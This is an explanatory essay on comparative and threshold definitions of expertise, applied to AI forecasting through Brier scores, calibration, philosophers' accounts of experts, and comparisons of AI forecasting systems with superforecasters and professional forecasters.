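# Comparative and threshold definitions of expertise in AI forecasting

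## What it means for a forecaster to be reliable, and two ways to define an expert

An expert, in the everyday sense, is someone whose opinion on a subject deserves more attention than most people's. Philosophers who have tried to make this precise disagree about how reliable an expert must be. Some hold that an expert only has to be more reliable than most people. Others hold that an expert must also be reliable in absolute terms. The disagreement hardly matters in a settled field such as structural engineering, where the people who outperform the public are also right most of the time. It matters in a field where the best judges outperform the public but still make many mistakes.

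Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence may be such a field. An AI forecaster predicts how AI will develop or what effects it will have, such as whether a system will pass a certain exam by a certain date. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and judged that AI experts had done better than the general public but had still underestimated the pace of progress. Suppose a forecaster is wrong more often than anyone would like but less wrong than nearly everyone else. Is this person an expert, and should other people adopt their forecasts?

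### Being an expert and having the name of one

Both definitions concern being an expert rather than having a reputation as one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman drew this distinction in *Experts* (2001), which much of the later debate takes as its starting point. He sets aside people with outstanding practical skills, such as violinists and billiards players, and concentrates on people with superior knowledge of a subject. He defines real expertise in terms of true and false beliefs. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be a real expert, whether or not they are right.

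Expertise and a reputation for it can each exist without the other. Grundmann, in a later chapter, *Experts*, points to scientific geniuses whom nobody recognised in their lifetime and to charlatans whom everybody trusted. Eder and Brössel, in their encyclopedia entry *Experts*, add a logical point: if expertise were only a matter of reputation, calling a celebrated quack a fake would be a contradiction, since the quack has the reputation.

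AI forecasters can become well known for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as a senior post at an AI company, a popular book, or a single famous prediction that came true. A hobbyist with a far better record may have no readers. But forecasting offers a check that many subjects lack. Grundmann, following Goldman, observes that a claim that only specialists can assess today may later become one that anybody can assess. Few people can calculate when a comet will appear, for example, but anyone can look up that night to see whether it does. Forecasts with a date and a clear criterion work the same way. They let laypeople, meaning people with no special knowledge of the subject and no record of skill in forecasting it, compare a forecaster's reputation with the record. Laypeople cannot yet make this comparison for forecasts about the end of the century.

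### Reliability for yes-or-no beliefs

Checking a record requires a measure of reliability. The standard measure for yes-or-no beliefs is the truth-ratio, Dunn's term in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* for the number of true beliefs divided by the number of all beliefs in the set. A forecaster who makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, 64 of which come true, has a truth-ratio of 0.64.

An expert needs more than a high truth-ratio, because someone can achieve one just by being cautious. Grundmann describes people who are highly reliable about a subject because they suspend judgement on almost everything in it. Someone who makes three safe predictions a year may never be wrong and still be of no use to anyone with a question. Grundmann therefore requires an expert to be able to reliably form many beliefs about the subject. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same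 list of questions.

A forecaster's record is also distinct from the reliability it is evidence for. Goldman requires an expert to have a stock of true answers to old questions and to be able to reach true answers to new ones. Reliability in this sense is a tendency, and a short run of successes may come from luck. A long record on varied questions is better evidence than a short one, but it is still a sample.

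### Reliability for probabilities

Most serious forecasters give probabilities, which are hard to call true or false. A forecast that gave an event a 70% chance was not simply wrong if the event did not happen. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, proposes that accuracy is to a degree of belief what truth is to a belief. A forecast is more accurate the closer its probability is to the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

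The usual way to measure the distance comes from a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, Glenn Brier. In its simplest form the Brier score for one question is the square of the gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*:

score = (*f* − *o*)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some AI system will pass a particular professional exam before the end of the year. If a system passes, the forecaster's score on that question is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none does, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The overall score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. It ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain of the right answer, to 1, for one who is always certain of the wrong answer. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, because the gap between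 forecast and outcome is always one half.

Published scores do not all use this scale. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) set out the original version for rain forecasts. That version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those on the 0-to-1 scale for the same forecasts. Beddor subtracts the score from 1, so that higher is better. All scores below use the 0-to-1 scale, with lower better.

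Squaring the gap has a purpose. Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no motive to state anything other than what they believed, and a little algebra shows that this one succeeds. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the score to expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is zero when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true chance. Exaggerating loses more on average than it gains. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has a worse one of 0.30.

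The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), reflects the uncertainty of the event itself and does not depend on the forecast. Dunn bases an objection on this term. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a red patch in a tree, in a place where 70% of red patches are cardinals, and reports a 70% chance of a cardinal. This watcher uses the clue perfectly and has an average score of 0.21. A second watcher sees blue patches, 95% of which are blue jays, but reports only a 60% chance of a jay. This watcher makes poor use of a much better clue, yet has a lower, and therefore better, average score of 0.17. Dunn concludes that the Brier score is the wrong measure of reliability and prefers one based on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen.

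Calibration also has a weakness, which Brier noticed in 1950. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without telling one occasion from another. That forecaster would score 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the actual forecasts, which separated wet periods from dry ones, scored about 0.095. Unlike calibration alone, the Brier score rewards this discrimination. Dunn's objection still applies when interpreting these scores. When two people answer the same questions, they face the same difficulty, so the lower score is the better performance, luck aside. A single score is harder to interpret, because 0.21 may be poor on easy questions and as good as anyone could manage on hard ones.

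Beddor's version of reliability accounts for luck by averaging accuracy over a range of similar situations, including ones that did not come about. Suppose that rain and sunshine are equally live possibilities, that one person gives rain a 90% chance and another gives it 20%, and that it rains. On the day, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.64, where lower is better. Averaged over both possibilities, the first scores 0.41 and the second 0.34, so the first person is less reliable despite scoring better on the day.

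### Forecasters A and B

To compare the definitions, suppose that two forecasters, A and B, and a large number of laypeople all answer the same questions about AI, with enough questions for luck to even out. Their answers can be compared with those from two mechanical rules. One gives 50% for every question. The other, a trend rule, derives probabilities from the assumption that recent rates of progress will continue. Simple rules like these, used as a yardstick for human forecasters, are called reference forecasts.

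The last column of the table puts each score in plainer terms, using a method described by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The method takes the square root of the score to find the size of error that, if made on every question, would produce the same score.

| Source of the forecasts | Average Brier score | Same score as someone who always says |
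|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.40 | 37% for events that happen, 63% for events that do not |
| Forecaster A | 0.30 | 45% for events that happen, 55% for events that do not |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 50% for everything |
| Forecaster B | 0.22 | 53% for events that happen, 47% for events that do not |
| Trend rule | 0.20 | 55% for events that happen, 45% for events that do not |

A and B both beat laypeople, but only B beats the fence-sitter, and neither beats the trend rule. The Brier skill score measures the size of these gaps. The University of Virginia Library defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the benchmark's. Against laypeople, A's skill is 0.25 and B's is 0.45. Against the trend rule, A's is −0.50 and B's is −0.10, where negative values mean the rule did better.

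Overconfidence can give a forecaster a worse Brier score than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. A layperson who always puts 80% on one answer, and whose favoured answer is right four times in ten, averages 0.40. If A always puts 90% on the favoured answer and is right 64% of the time, A averages about 0.30. A is then well ahead of a coin toss by truth-ratio but worse than someone who always says 50% by Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Kučinskas and colleagues describe the opposite case, a forecaster who says 51% for events that happen and 49% for events that do not. This forecaster leans the right way every time but scores 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%. Whether A counts as reliable in absolute terms can therefore depend on the measure as well as on the level required.

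### Three definitions and two questions

No definition of an expert commands wide agreement, as Eder and Brössel report, and the rival accounts differ over whether to count true beliefs, knowledge, evidence or understanding. For forecasting the relevant achievement is reliability, and three definitions matter:

- On the comparative definition, an expert is someone more reliable about a subject than most people are.
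- On the threshold definition, an expert is someone who reaches some absolute level of reliability about the subject, however others perform.
- On the combined definition, an expert is someone who is both more reliable than most people and above an absolute level.

The philosopher David Coady holds the comparative view. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, quotes him as saying that an expert has "a significantly greater store of accurate information" about a subject than most people. Goldman and Grundmann both combine the two views, requiring an expert to be better than most people and also to reach some absolute level of attainment.

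The bar is the absolute level of reliability that the threshold and combined definitions require, and the comparison class is the group of people a candidate must outperform. If the comparison class is laypeople, A and B are both experts under the comparative definition. The other two definitions can't be applied until someone sets the bar. If experts must score below 0.25, B qualifies and A does not. If they must do at least as well as the trend rule, neither qualifies. A relative expert is someone who is more reliable than laypeople but falls below the bar. A is a relative expert under either bar, and B is one only if the trend rule sets it. The threshold and combined definitions agree about A and B wherever the bar is set, because both forecasters have beaten the public. The two definitions disagree only in a subject that most people have mastered, where nearly everyone can be an expert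 under the threshold definition but not under the combined one.

None of this determines how anyone should use A's forecasts. Grundmann lists "What is an expert?" and "How much weight should laypeople assign to expert testimony?" as separate questions, along with a third about how laypeople can recognise experts. The question of weight is about deference, which means letting another person's opinion settle or shift one's own because of who holds it. Deference comes in degrees. A layperson might move slightly towards A's forecast, or she might adopt it outright and put her own reasons aside, which is pre-emptive deference.

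Many philosophers closely connect calling someone an expert with deferring to them. Alexandra writes that to call someone an expert is typically to treat that person's opinion as a replacement for one's own reasons. Grundmann requires a definition of expertise to preserve this connection, which is part of his case for a threshold. But the connection needs an argument. Someone could reject it by calling A an expert while advising laypeople not to copy A's forecasts, or by denying that A is an expert while advising laypeople to give those forecasts some weight. Whether or not A counts as an expert, a layperson with a typical score of 0.40 would lower it to 0.30 by copying all of A's forecasts, and to 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

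## The comparative view: an expert is more reliable than most people

Forecaster A is an expert under the comparative definition, despite scoring worse than someone who always forecasts 50%. Coady's 2012 version requires only the "significantly greater store of accurate information" that Alexandra quotes, and sets no minimum amount.

In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce explains that Coady rejects a threshold for expertise because of the job experts do. For Coady, an expert is someone laypeople can go to for accurate answers. People who are significantly better informed than most of their community can do that job, so Coady counts them as experts "whether or not they are well-informed from a God's-eye point of view", meaning in comparison with the whole truth about the subject.

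Croce illustrates the point with Emma, a young member of a closed community whose leader claims to heal the sick by spiritual power. Emma reads an introductory medical textbook and begins to challenge the leader. She would not meet any sensible threshold for medical expertise, but she can give her neighbours true answers they don't have. On Coady's view, she is an expert in her community.

Croce accepts this conclusion only on the assumption that experts exist to help laypeople, and rejects that assumption. On Croce's account, experts advance their subject by answering its disputed questions, which Emma presumably can't do with one textbook. In forecasting, helping laypeople and advancing the subject are hard to separate. Nobody yet knows whether AI will replace most translators by 2035, so a forecaster who helps a layperson with that question is also trying to answer an open question in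 the field.

For the same reason, a "store" of information is an awkward way to measure a forecaster. An AI researcher may know a lot about how current systems work and still predict their progress badly. Alexandra finds Coady's definition too narrow, partly because some people are experts because they can find out things that others can't. Comparing people by their reliability, which includes success on new questions, answers this objection.

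In 2018, Goldman similarly defined an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about a subject than most people do, and then added a threshold to the definition. Croce reports that Coady and the philosopher Oliver Scholz object to the requirement of fewer false beliefs, because people who study a subject have more chances to be wrong. Someone who makes 500 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 350 right has 150 false beliefs, while a layperson who never considered the questions has none. Goldman suggests requiring a comparatively high ratio of true to false beliefs instead, which makes the definition about reliability again.

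In *Who's the Best?*, the psychologists Weiss and Shanteau (2014) argue that expertise is a continuum and that experts are the best performers on it. They reject the dictionary's idea that an expert is someone who performs above a threshold level after enough training. Their definition is stricter than Coady's because outperforming most people isn't enough. A does that, but B outperforms A, and a third forecaster might outperform both.

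Weiss and Shanteau treat a judge as a measuring instrument with three properties. A good thermometer gives different readings at different temperatures (discrimination), repeats its reading when the temperature is the same (consistency) and gives the right reading (validity). Validity is usually hard to establish because it requires knowing the truth, so they combine the other two properties in an index that can be calculated without it. The index can't replace a record of accuracy, though it is appealing for forecasts about the 2040s, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A forecaster who gave 10% to everything that went on to happen and 90% to everything that did not would discriminate perfectly and consistently, but would have a Brier score of 0.81.

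### Old physicians, arbitrary lines and the person to ask

One argument for the comparative view is historical. In Goldman's example, the best physician of the eighth century had many more false beliefs about medicine than an average physician today, yet was plausibly a medical expert for the period. This is hard to explain if expertise requires meeting a fixed bar. *Expertise and Cognition* uses Copernicus to illustrate the same difficulty. If he would miss the bar today, he also missed it in the sixteenth century, because the truths of physics have not changed. Defenders of a bar can lower it for earlier periods, but a bar that depends on what people of the time could achieve is already partly comparative.

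In *Expertise Explained*, Miranda Vilchis (2025) handles such cases by defining expertise relative to a group. Newton was a seventeenth-century expert in physics but is not a twenty-first-century one, just as a school's sprint champion is an expert among its pupils but not among Olympic finalists. Neither status depends on anyone's opinion. The champion is in fact faster than the other pupils, even though an Olympian is faster still.

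The physician example supports the comparative view as an account of how people use the word "expert". It gives less support to the idea that an expert is worth consulting. If the remedies of the time did more harm than rest did, even the best physician's patients might have been better off resting.

Another argument for the comparative definition is that it only needs to rank people, whereas any threshold looks arbitrary. Eder and Brössel ask how much of all the possible knowledge about physics a person must have to qualify as an expert, and doubt that anyone can quantify it. Forecasting, unlike physics, has a measure in Brier scores, but someone must still choose the cutoff. A threshold of 0.25 would count a forecaster who scores 0.249 as an expert but not one who scores 0.251, although nobody who consulted them both would notice the difference.

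The comparative view also fits the practice of asking whoever knows more. LibreTexts' *Expertise*, part of an online textbook, notes that experts need not be infallible and imagines a subject on which experts are right 60% of the time and everyone else 50%. Over a hundred decisions, following those experts would prevent about ten mistakes. But people who want an answer look for the best source they can reach, and they have little reason to settle for someone more reliable than most people if they can ask someone better still. The practice therefore supports Weiss and Shanteau's ranking more than Coady's definition, and it makes a forecaster's value depend on who else is available.

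### Too many experts, or none

"More reliable than most people" is an easy condition to meet. Eder and Brössel point out that 49% of a population could count as experts on many subjects, since everyone or nearly everyone in the upper half outperforms most other people.

Coady's word "significantly" helps with this objection. Suppose 1,000 people answer the same questions about AI and their Brier scores spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.60. Almost 500 people beat the middle score of 0.40. If an expert must improve on the middle score by at least a quarter, scoring 0.30 or lower, about 250 people qualify. If the required improvement is 45%, to 0.22 or lower, about 50 do. If all the scores lay between 0.38 and 0.42, nobody would qualify under either rule, which seems right for a subject in which nobody stands out.

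For this definition to work, "significantly" has to mean "by a large margin", not "statistically significantly". A gap is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, so with enough questions even the gap between 0.399 and 0.400 could qualify. Requiring a large margin brings back the problem of arbitrary lines, because someone has to choose between a quarter, 45% and any other figure. The comparative definition's one remaining distinctive feature is that the score a candidate must reach changes when other people improve.

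Requiring experts to outperform most people by a wide margin does not solve the problem of populations that include many children. Eder and Brössel observe that an educated adult easily outperforms most of such a population, and the gap may be enormous. The remedy is to change the comparison class, for instance by counting only adults. Surveys about AI face a milder version of the problem if many respondents have never thought about the questions, since reading the news may be enough to outperform them by a wide margin.

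Eder and Brössel report an objection from the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson. If every layperson in a subject died and only the experts survived, most of the survivors would no longer be better than most people. On the comparative definition, they would lose their expertise, although they would know as much as before. Watson finds this implausible. Requiring experts to be "significantly" better makes the result worse, since even fewer survivors would qualify.

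One reply, suggested by Miranda Vilchis's approach, is that the survivors are still experts relative to the population that used to exist, as Newton is still an expert relative to people of the seventeenth century. The reply works, but it fixes the comparison class at a past date, which makes the definition equivalent to a threshold. If laypeople averaged 0.40 in that year, then "better than the laypeople of that year" means "better than 0.40", whatever anyone scores afterwards.

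### Better than whom?

Under the comparative view, whether someone counts as an expert in forecasting AI can depend on whether they are compared with the general public, educated volunteers who enjoy forecasting, or AI researchers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports an example from the Spring 2026 Cup, a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus in which people compete with forecasting programs. One program ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. With the same forecasts, it also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half. A human with these results would be an expert relative to everyone who entered, but below average among those who answered most of the questions.

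AI researchers know more about AI than the volunteers do, but the volunteers may have had more practice at turning evidence into probabilities, so the researchers are not necessarily the most accurate forecasters. Finding out which group forecasts better requires scoring both on the same questions.

The right comparison group depends partly on the alternatives available to the person asking. A layperson deciding whether to listen to A or rely on her own guess should compare A with people like herself. A minister who could call on a dozen advisers should compare them with each other, because knowing that one of them is more reliable than the public is little help in choosing among them.

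The subject needs limits as well. Coady argues that there can be no moral experts because morality is "too vast and amorphous" for anyone to be significantly better informed about it than most people. Alexandra replies that history and law are vast too, and both have experts. Still, Coady's worry has some force for "the future of AI", which includes exam results, new laws, job losses and the risk of catastrophe. A forecaster may be far better than the public at predicting exam results but no better at predicting legislation, and would then be an expert only on exam results.

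### When laypeople can consult a forecasting system

A layperson's alternatives now include AI forecasting systems. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that such a system is usually a general model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with a company that builds one of these systems, reports that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

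Suppose most laypeople begin to copy a system with an average Brier score of 0.21. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.22, so neither is now more reliable than most people, although neither has become worse. Defenders of the comparative view can reply that the comparison should cover only what people work out for themselves. Eder and Brössel similarly argue that nobody inherits Einstein's track record by adopting his beliefs. On that reading A and B are still experts. But the system would give a layperson better answers than either of them, so she can no longer choose whom to ask by finding out who the experts are. Coady's reason for not setting a threshold was to guide laypeople to accurate answers.

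Systems this good may already exist for some kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, combines dataset questions, generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, with market questions, taken from prediction platforms. Several systems' overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

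"Indistinguishable" is a weaker finding than "equal". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The test found no clear difference, but a modest one could exist. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with the systems being ahead.

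*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes that AI systems have even matched superforecasters. The company objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while developers have kept improving the systems. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the two-year gap and acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work and update their forecasts in teams, and that teams outperformed individuals in its earlier randomised trials. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

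These are good reasons to doubt that the systems match superforecasters at their best. They matter less to a layperson choosing between a system's forecast and her own guess, because a system that is nearly as accurate as superforecasters working alone is probably much more accurate than she is.

Metaculus avoids using an old baseline by comparing a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best systems on new questions. The table gives the systems' average score per question against the professionals, from *FutureEval Spring Results* and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero would mean a tie, and negative scores mean the professionals did better.

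| Season | Systems' score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as leading by a large margin in every contest, but the 2026 results no longer support that description. In the summer, the gap was so small that equally good teams would produce one at least that large about 94% of the time. Still, four of the ten individual professionals beat every system.

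Wilson reports that a team of the ten best systems nearly tied with the professionals in the summer, while a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08. A layperson who picks a system without looking at its record may therefore get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

Where a busy prediction market covers a question, an AI system may be unnecessary because the market price is available for free. *The copier line* compares 527 entrants on ForecastBench with the market prices available when they made their forecasts, and finds that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably did better. A human forecaster would also have to beat the price to be worth consulting on such questions.

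None of these contests is specifically about AI, and Good Judgment notes that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. The results are most relevant to questions such as whether a company will release a model by March. Neither people nor forecasting systems have a comparable record on what AI will do by 2040, so a layperson asking that question can't use scores to choose between A and a machine.

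## The threshold view: an expert must also be reliable in absolute terms

Someone who is better informed than most people may still know little about a subject if most people are badly wrong about it. Goldman made this point in 2001 with an imaginary man called Jones. Almost everyone around Jones has many false beliefs about some subject. Jones shares most of these beliefs but not all, so he is slightly better informed. Goldman denies that this makes Jones an expert, because an expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject, a threshold that doesn't depend on how other people perform.

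Coady can also deny that Jones is an expert, because he requires experts to be significantly better informed than most people and Jones is only slightly ahead. The example would divide Coady and Goldman only if Jones were far ahead of most people and still mostly wrong. If most people could answer 5 out of 100 questions correctly and Jones could answer 30, he would be an expert on Coady's definition, but Goldman would presumably still say that he is not.

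In 2018 Goldman added a case with a wider gap. An astronomer has discovered a planet in a distant galaxy, and hardly anyone else knows that it exists. She has only three beliefs about the planet, all of them true, and Goldman doubts that these are enough to make her an expert on it. Not everyone will share this reaction, since a journalist with a question about the planet has nobody better to ask.

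Jones has too many false beliefs, while the astronomer has none but knows too little. A threshold could therefore apply to accuracy or to how much a person knows. Jones is the more useful example for forecasting tournaments, because everyone answers the same questions and only accuracy is left to measure.

### Definitions with and without a comparison

Goldman's 2018 definition, which he labels TL2 (for "truth-linked"), combines a comparison with a bar. Someone is an expert on a subject if and only if she

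- has more true beliefs about it than most people do, and fewer false ones, and
- has a very substantial number of true beliefs about it in absolute terms.

Goldman does not say how many true beliefs are enough to make someone an expert. He argues that "expert" is a vague word, so a good definition should be vague too. This is a fair answer to the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald. The answer is less helpful to someone deciding whether to hire a forecaster who is close to the threshold.

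For forecasting, TL2 has a more serious problem: its bar counts true beliefs and ignores false ones. Suppose everyone answers the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Most people get 4,000 right, and one forecaster gets 4,500 right. She has more true beliefs than most people, fewer false ones, and a very substantial number of true ones, so TL2 classes her as an expert, even though tossing a coin would have got about 5,000 right. A useful bar for forecasters has to apply to the share of answers that are right, or to a measure such as the Brier score, rather than to the number of right answers.

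Goldman also describes a purely absolute definition, an approach he credits to the philosopher Holly Smith. Anyone with enough true beliefs and a similarly good record of avoiding error is an expert under this definition, even if most other people are just as good. Most native speakers of English could then be experts in English. Goldman does not choose between the definitions, because he thinks people use the word "expert" differently in different contexts.

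Miranda Vilchis discusses a similar case with the opposite result. A typical high-school student in Beijing has learned to write more than 3,000 Chinese characters. On Miranda Vilchis's relational account, the student is an expert in Chinese calligraphy compared with people in Europe but not compared with people in China. On the purely absolute definition, the comparison makes no difference, so if the student is an expert in Europe, most of his classmates in Beijing are experts too. Grundmann regards this kind of result as a mistake because he thinks the meaning of "expert" rules out everybody being an expert at the same task.

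One clear advantage of the purely absolute definition is that experts keep their status in Watson's thought experiment, in which all the laypeople die. Under both the comparative and combined definitions, most of the surviving experts would lose their status, however reliable they are.

### Grundmann's route to "sufficiently competent"

Grundmann reaches a threshold definition by starting with simple definitions and revising them. He tests each one against claims about experts that he considers platitudes, such as that nobody becomes an expert just by reading a lot of truths. He admits that one of these claims, that laypeople should defer to experts, is somewhat controversial.

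The simplest definition requires only that an expert have more true beliefs about a subject than most people do. Grundmann's counterexample is Ben, who believes almost anything he hears and lives among sceptics who believe very little about the subject. Ben therefore has more true beliefs about it than they do, but also many false ones. A sceptic who realised this would have no good reason to trust him.

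Since counting beliefs fails, Grundmann turns to competence, meaning the ability to reliably form many beliefs about the subject. On this view, an expert is someone more competent than the majority. But if the majority is extremely incompetent, someone a little better may still be wrong more often than right. A layperson with a yes-or-no question would then do well to believe the opposite of what this person said. To exclude such people, Grundmann's definition VA4 requires an expert at a given time to be both more competent than the majority at that time and "sufficiently competent".

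Under VA4, people who rely entirely on someone else's competence can still qualify as experts. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who answers his questions at once. Max can therefore produce any number of true mathematical beliefs, so he meets any reasonable threshold. Similarly, a layperson who copied all of B's forecasts would score 0.22, as B does, so if B is an expert under VA4, she is too.

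Grundmann considers defining expertise by knowledge or understanding instead of competence, with a threshold in both versions. He includes one in the knowledge version because someone who knows more than most people may still not know the answer to the question at hand. This version doesn't exclude Max, who learns a great deal from Andrew. Requiring understanding does exclude him, because Andrew can tell him that a theorem is true without Max grasping why. But Grundmann thinks this requirement also excludes the mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to hard problems without proofs. Eder and Brössel question this, since Ramanujan's insight looks like a model case of the grasp that understanding involves.

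Under Grundmann's final definition, an expert has more evidence about the subject than the majority, has better skills for reasoning from that evidence, and is sufficiently competent as a result. Max does not qualify because his competence comes from Andrew, not from any mathematical evidence or skill of his own.

The requirement of sufficient competence matters more in the final definition than in VA4. Under VA4, an AI researcher whose forecasts were worse than the public's would fail the comparison. The final definition compares evidence and reasoning, and the researcher may well be ahead of the public on both. Their forecasts could still be bad if the evidence about today's systems is a poor guide to future ones, and only the competence requirement takes the accuracy of those forecasts into account.

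The table applies four definitions to B, who scores 0.22, using an illustrative threshold of 0.25. The columns show whether B counts as an expert if B's methods or other people's scores change.

| Definition | B as first described | B copies every forecast from someone else | Most laypeople match B's evidence and skill, and score 0.21 | Most laypeople copy a system that scores 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
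| More competent than the majority | Expert | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert |
| More competent than the majority and above the bar (VA4) | Expert | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert |
| Grundmann's final definition | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert | Expert |
| Above the bar, with no comparison | Expert | Expert | Expert | Expert |

A, who scores 0.30, fails every definition that includes this bar. Under the purely comparative definition, A is an expert only while most laypeople score worse than 0.30. Grundmann's final definition gives the most natural answers about copying, since B gains no expertise by copying someone and loses none when laypeople copy a machine. If laypeople themselves become as well informed and as skilled as B, whether B is still an expert depends on whether an expert must stand out from laypeople.

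### Ptolemy, Gall and Democritus

Grundmann uses two historical figures to argue that a definition of expertise needs both a comparison and a threshold. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy was an expert compared with most people of his time, but he would not be one today, because every high-school student now knows that the Earth goes round the Sun. Franz Gall, a phrenologist, judged people's personalities from the shapes of their skulls. Nobody can competently judge personality that way, so in Grundmann's view Gall never met the threshold and was never an expert.

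However, Gall's case doesn't show that a threshold is necessary. If skull shape is unrelated to personality, his readings were no better than other people's guesses, so the comparative definition excludes him too. The threshold would make a difference only if he had judged personality better than most people and still been unreliable.

Ptolemy is harder to place than Grundmann suggests. He put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so it isn't obvious that he cleared a fixed bar even in his own day. But he could predict where the planets would appear in the sky well enough that astronomers relied on his methods for more than a thousand years. He clears a reasonable bar for predicting planetary positions, but he would probably still outperform most people today, few of whom could say where Mars will be next month without looking it up. Today's students know more than he did about the layout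 of the solar system, but on that subject he was already below the bar in his own time.

Grundmann can keep both verdicts only if "astronomy" combines the two subjects so that Ptolemy is reliable enough overall but still behind a modern student. That might work if some questions counted for more than others. Goldman (2018) says a better definition would focus on beliefs that are important for understanding the subject, but he sees no easy way to spell this out.

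Fileva offers a better test of the threshold in *What Do Experts Know?*, starting with undergraduates who have taken a chemistry course. They know more chemistry than most people, but they are not all experts. A defender of the comparative view could then require a much higher rank, such as the top 0.01% of the population. Fileva responds with the example of Democritus, the ancient Greek philosopher who held that matter is made of atoms. He may have had more true beliefs about matter than anyone else alive at the time, but it does not follow that he was an expert on what matter is made of.

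Coady cannot deal with Democritus as easily as with Jones, because even the most demanding comparison with contemporaries would not exclude the person at the top. Democritus may fall short because he had too few true beliefs or because he had too little evidence for them, and the example doesn't settle which. Ptolemy was wrong about the solar system, but his method kept giving good answers to new questions. A long forecasting record is evidence of the ability to give such answers, which may be why Ptolemy seems a better candidate for expertise than Democritus.

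### A bar that moves with the period

Watson objects to a fixed bar for expertise. Eder and Brössel report his claim that most of what Newton and Copernicus believed about astrophysics was false, so even Newton might never have been an expert, depending on where the bar is. In a passage quoted by Ferreira Filho in *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach*, Watson rejects the reply that Newton was an expert in his own time, on the grounds that the truths of physics have not changed. He adds that if physicists two hundred years from now overturn current physics, today's physicists are not experts either.

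Ferreira Filho suggests that Goldman could accept that if the great physicists of the past had mostly false beliefs, they were not experts, and people only thought they were. A definition of expertise might also describe an ideal that few or no people reach, which would still be useful as a standard for judging candidates. Goldman accepts that it may take decades or even centuries to find out whether someone was an expert.

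Accepting this result makes the word "expert" nearly useless to anyone who needs advice now. But the objection depends on sorting beliefs into true and false, and Newton scores much better on a measure that gives credit for being close. Engineers still use his mechanics because its predictions are almost exactly right for everyday objects. Watson's worry about the future is also less serious for forecasts that have come due, because a new theory may show that a physicist's beliefs were false, but it cannot change whether an AI system passed an exam in March.

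According to Eder and Brössel, Watson's own solution is to let the threshold vary by period, so that Newton and Copernicus meet the threshold of their time. This can be reconciled with what Watson says about truth in the quoted passage and in *Expertise and Cognition* if the threshold does not measure truth. Almassi, in a review of Watson's book, describes Watson's account as requiring a high level of understanding and performance of the activities distinctive of a subject's practitioners in a given era. Newton understood and practised seventeenth-century physics superbly, whatever physicists believe now.

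The same standard also counts more doubtful candidates as experts. Germ theory replaced miasma theory, which held that diseases come from bad air given off by decomposing matter. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) still calls the defenders of miasma theory "experts, to be sure", and notes that their theory was consistent with a variety of observations. But Gall was highly skilled at the practices of phrenology, so if mastering the practices of one's time is enough, he was an expert too. Almassi mentions that Watson's book takes up this problem for "potentially hollow domains" such as creationism and parapsychology. To exclude Gall, the standard must require some connection to getting things right.

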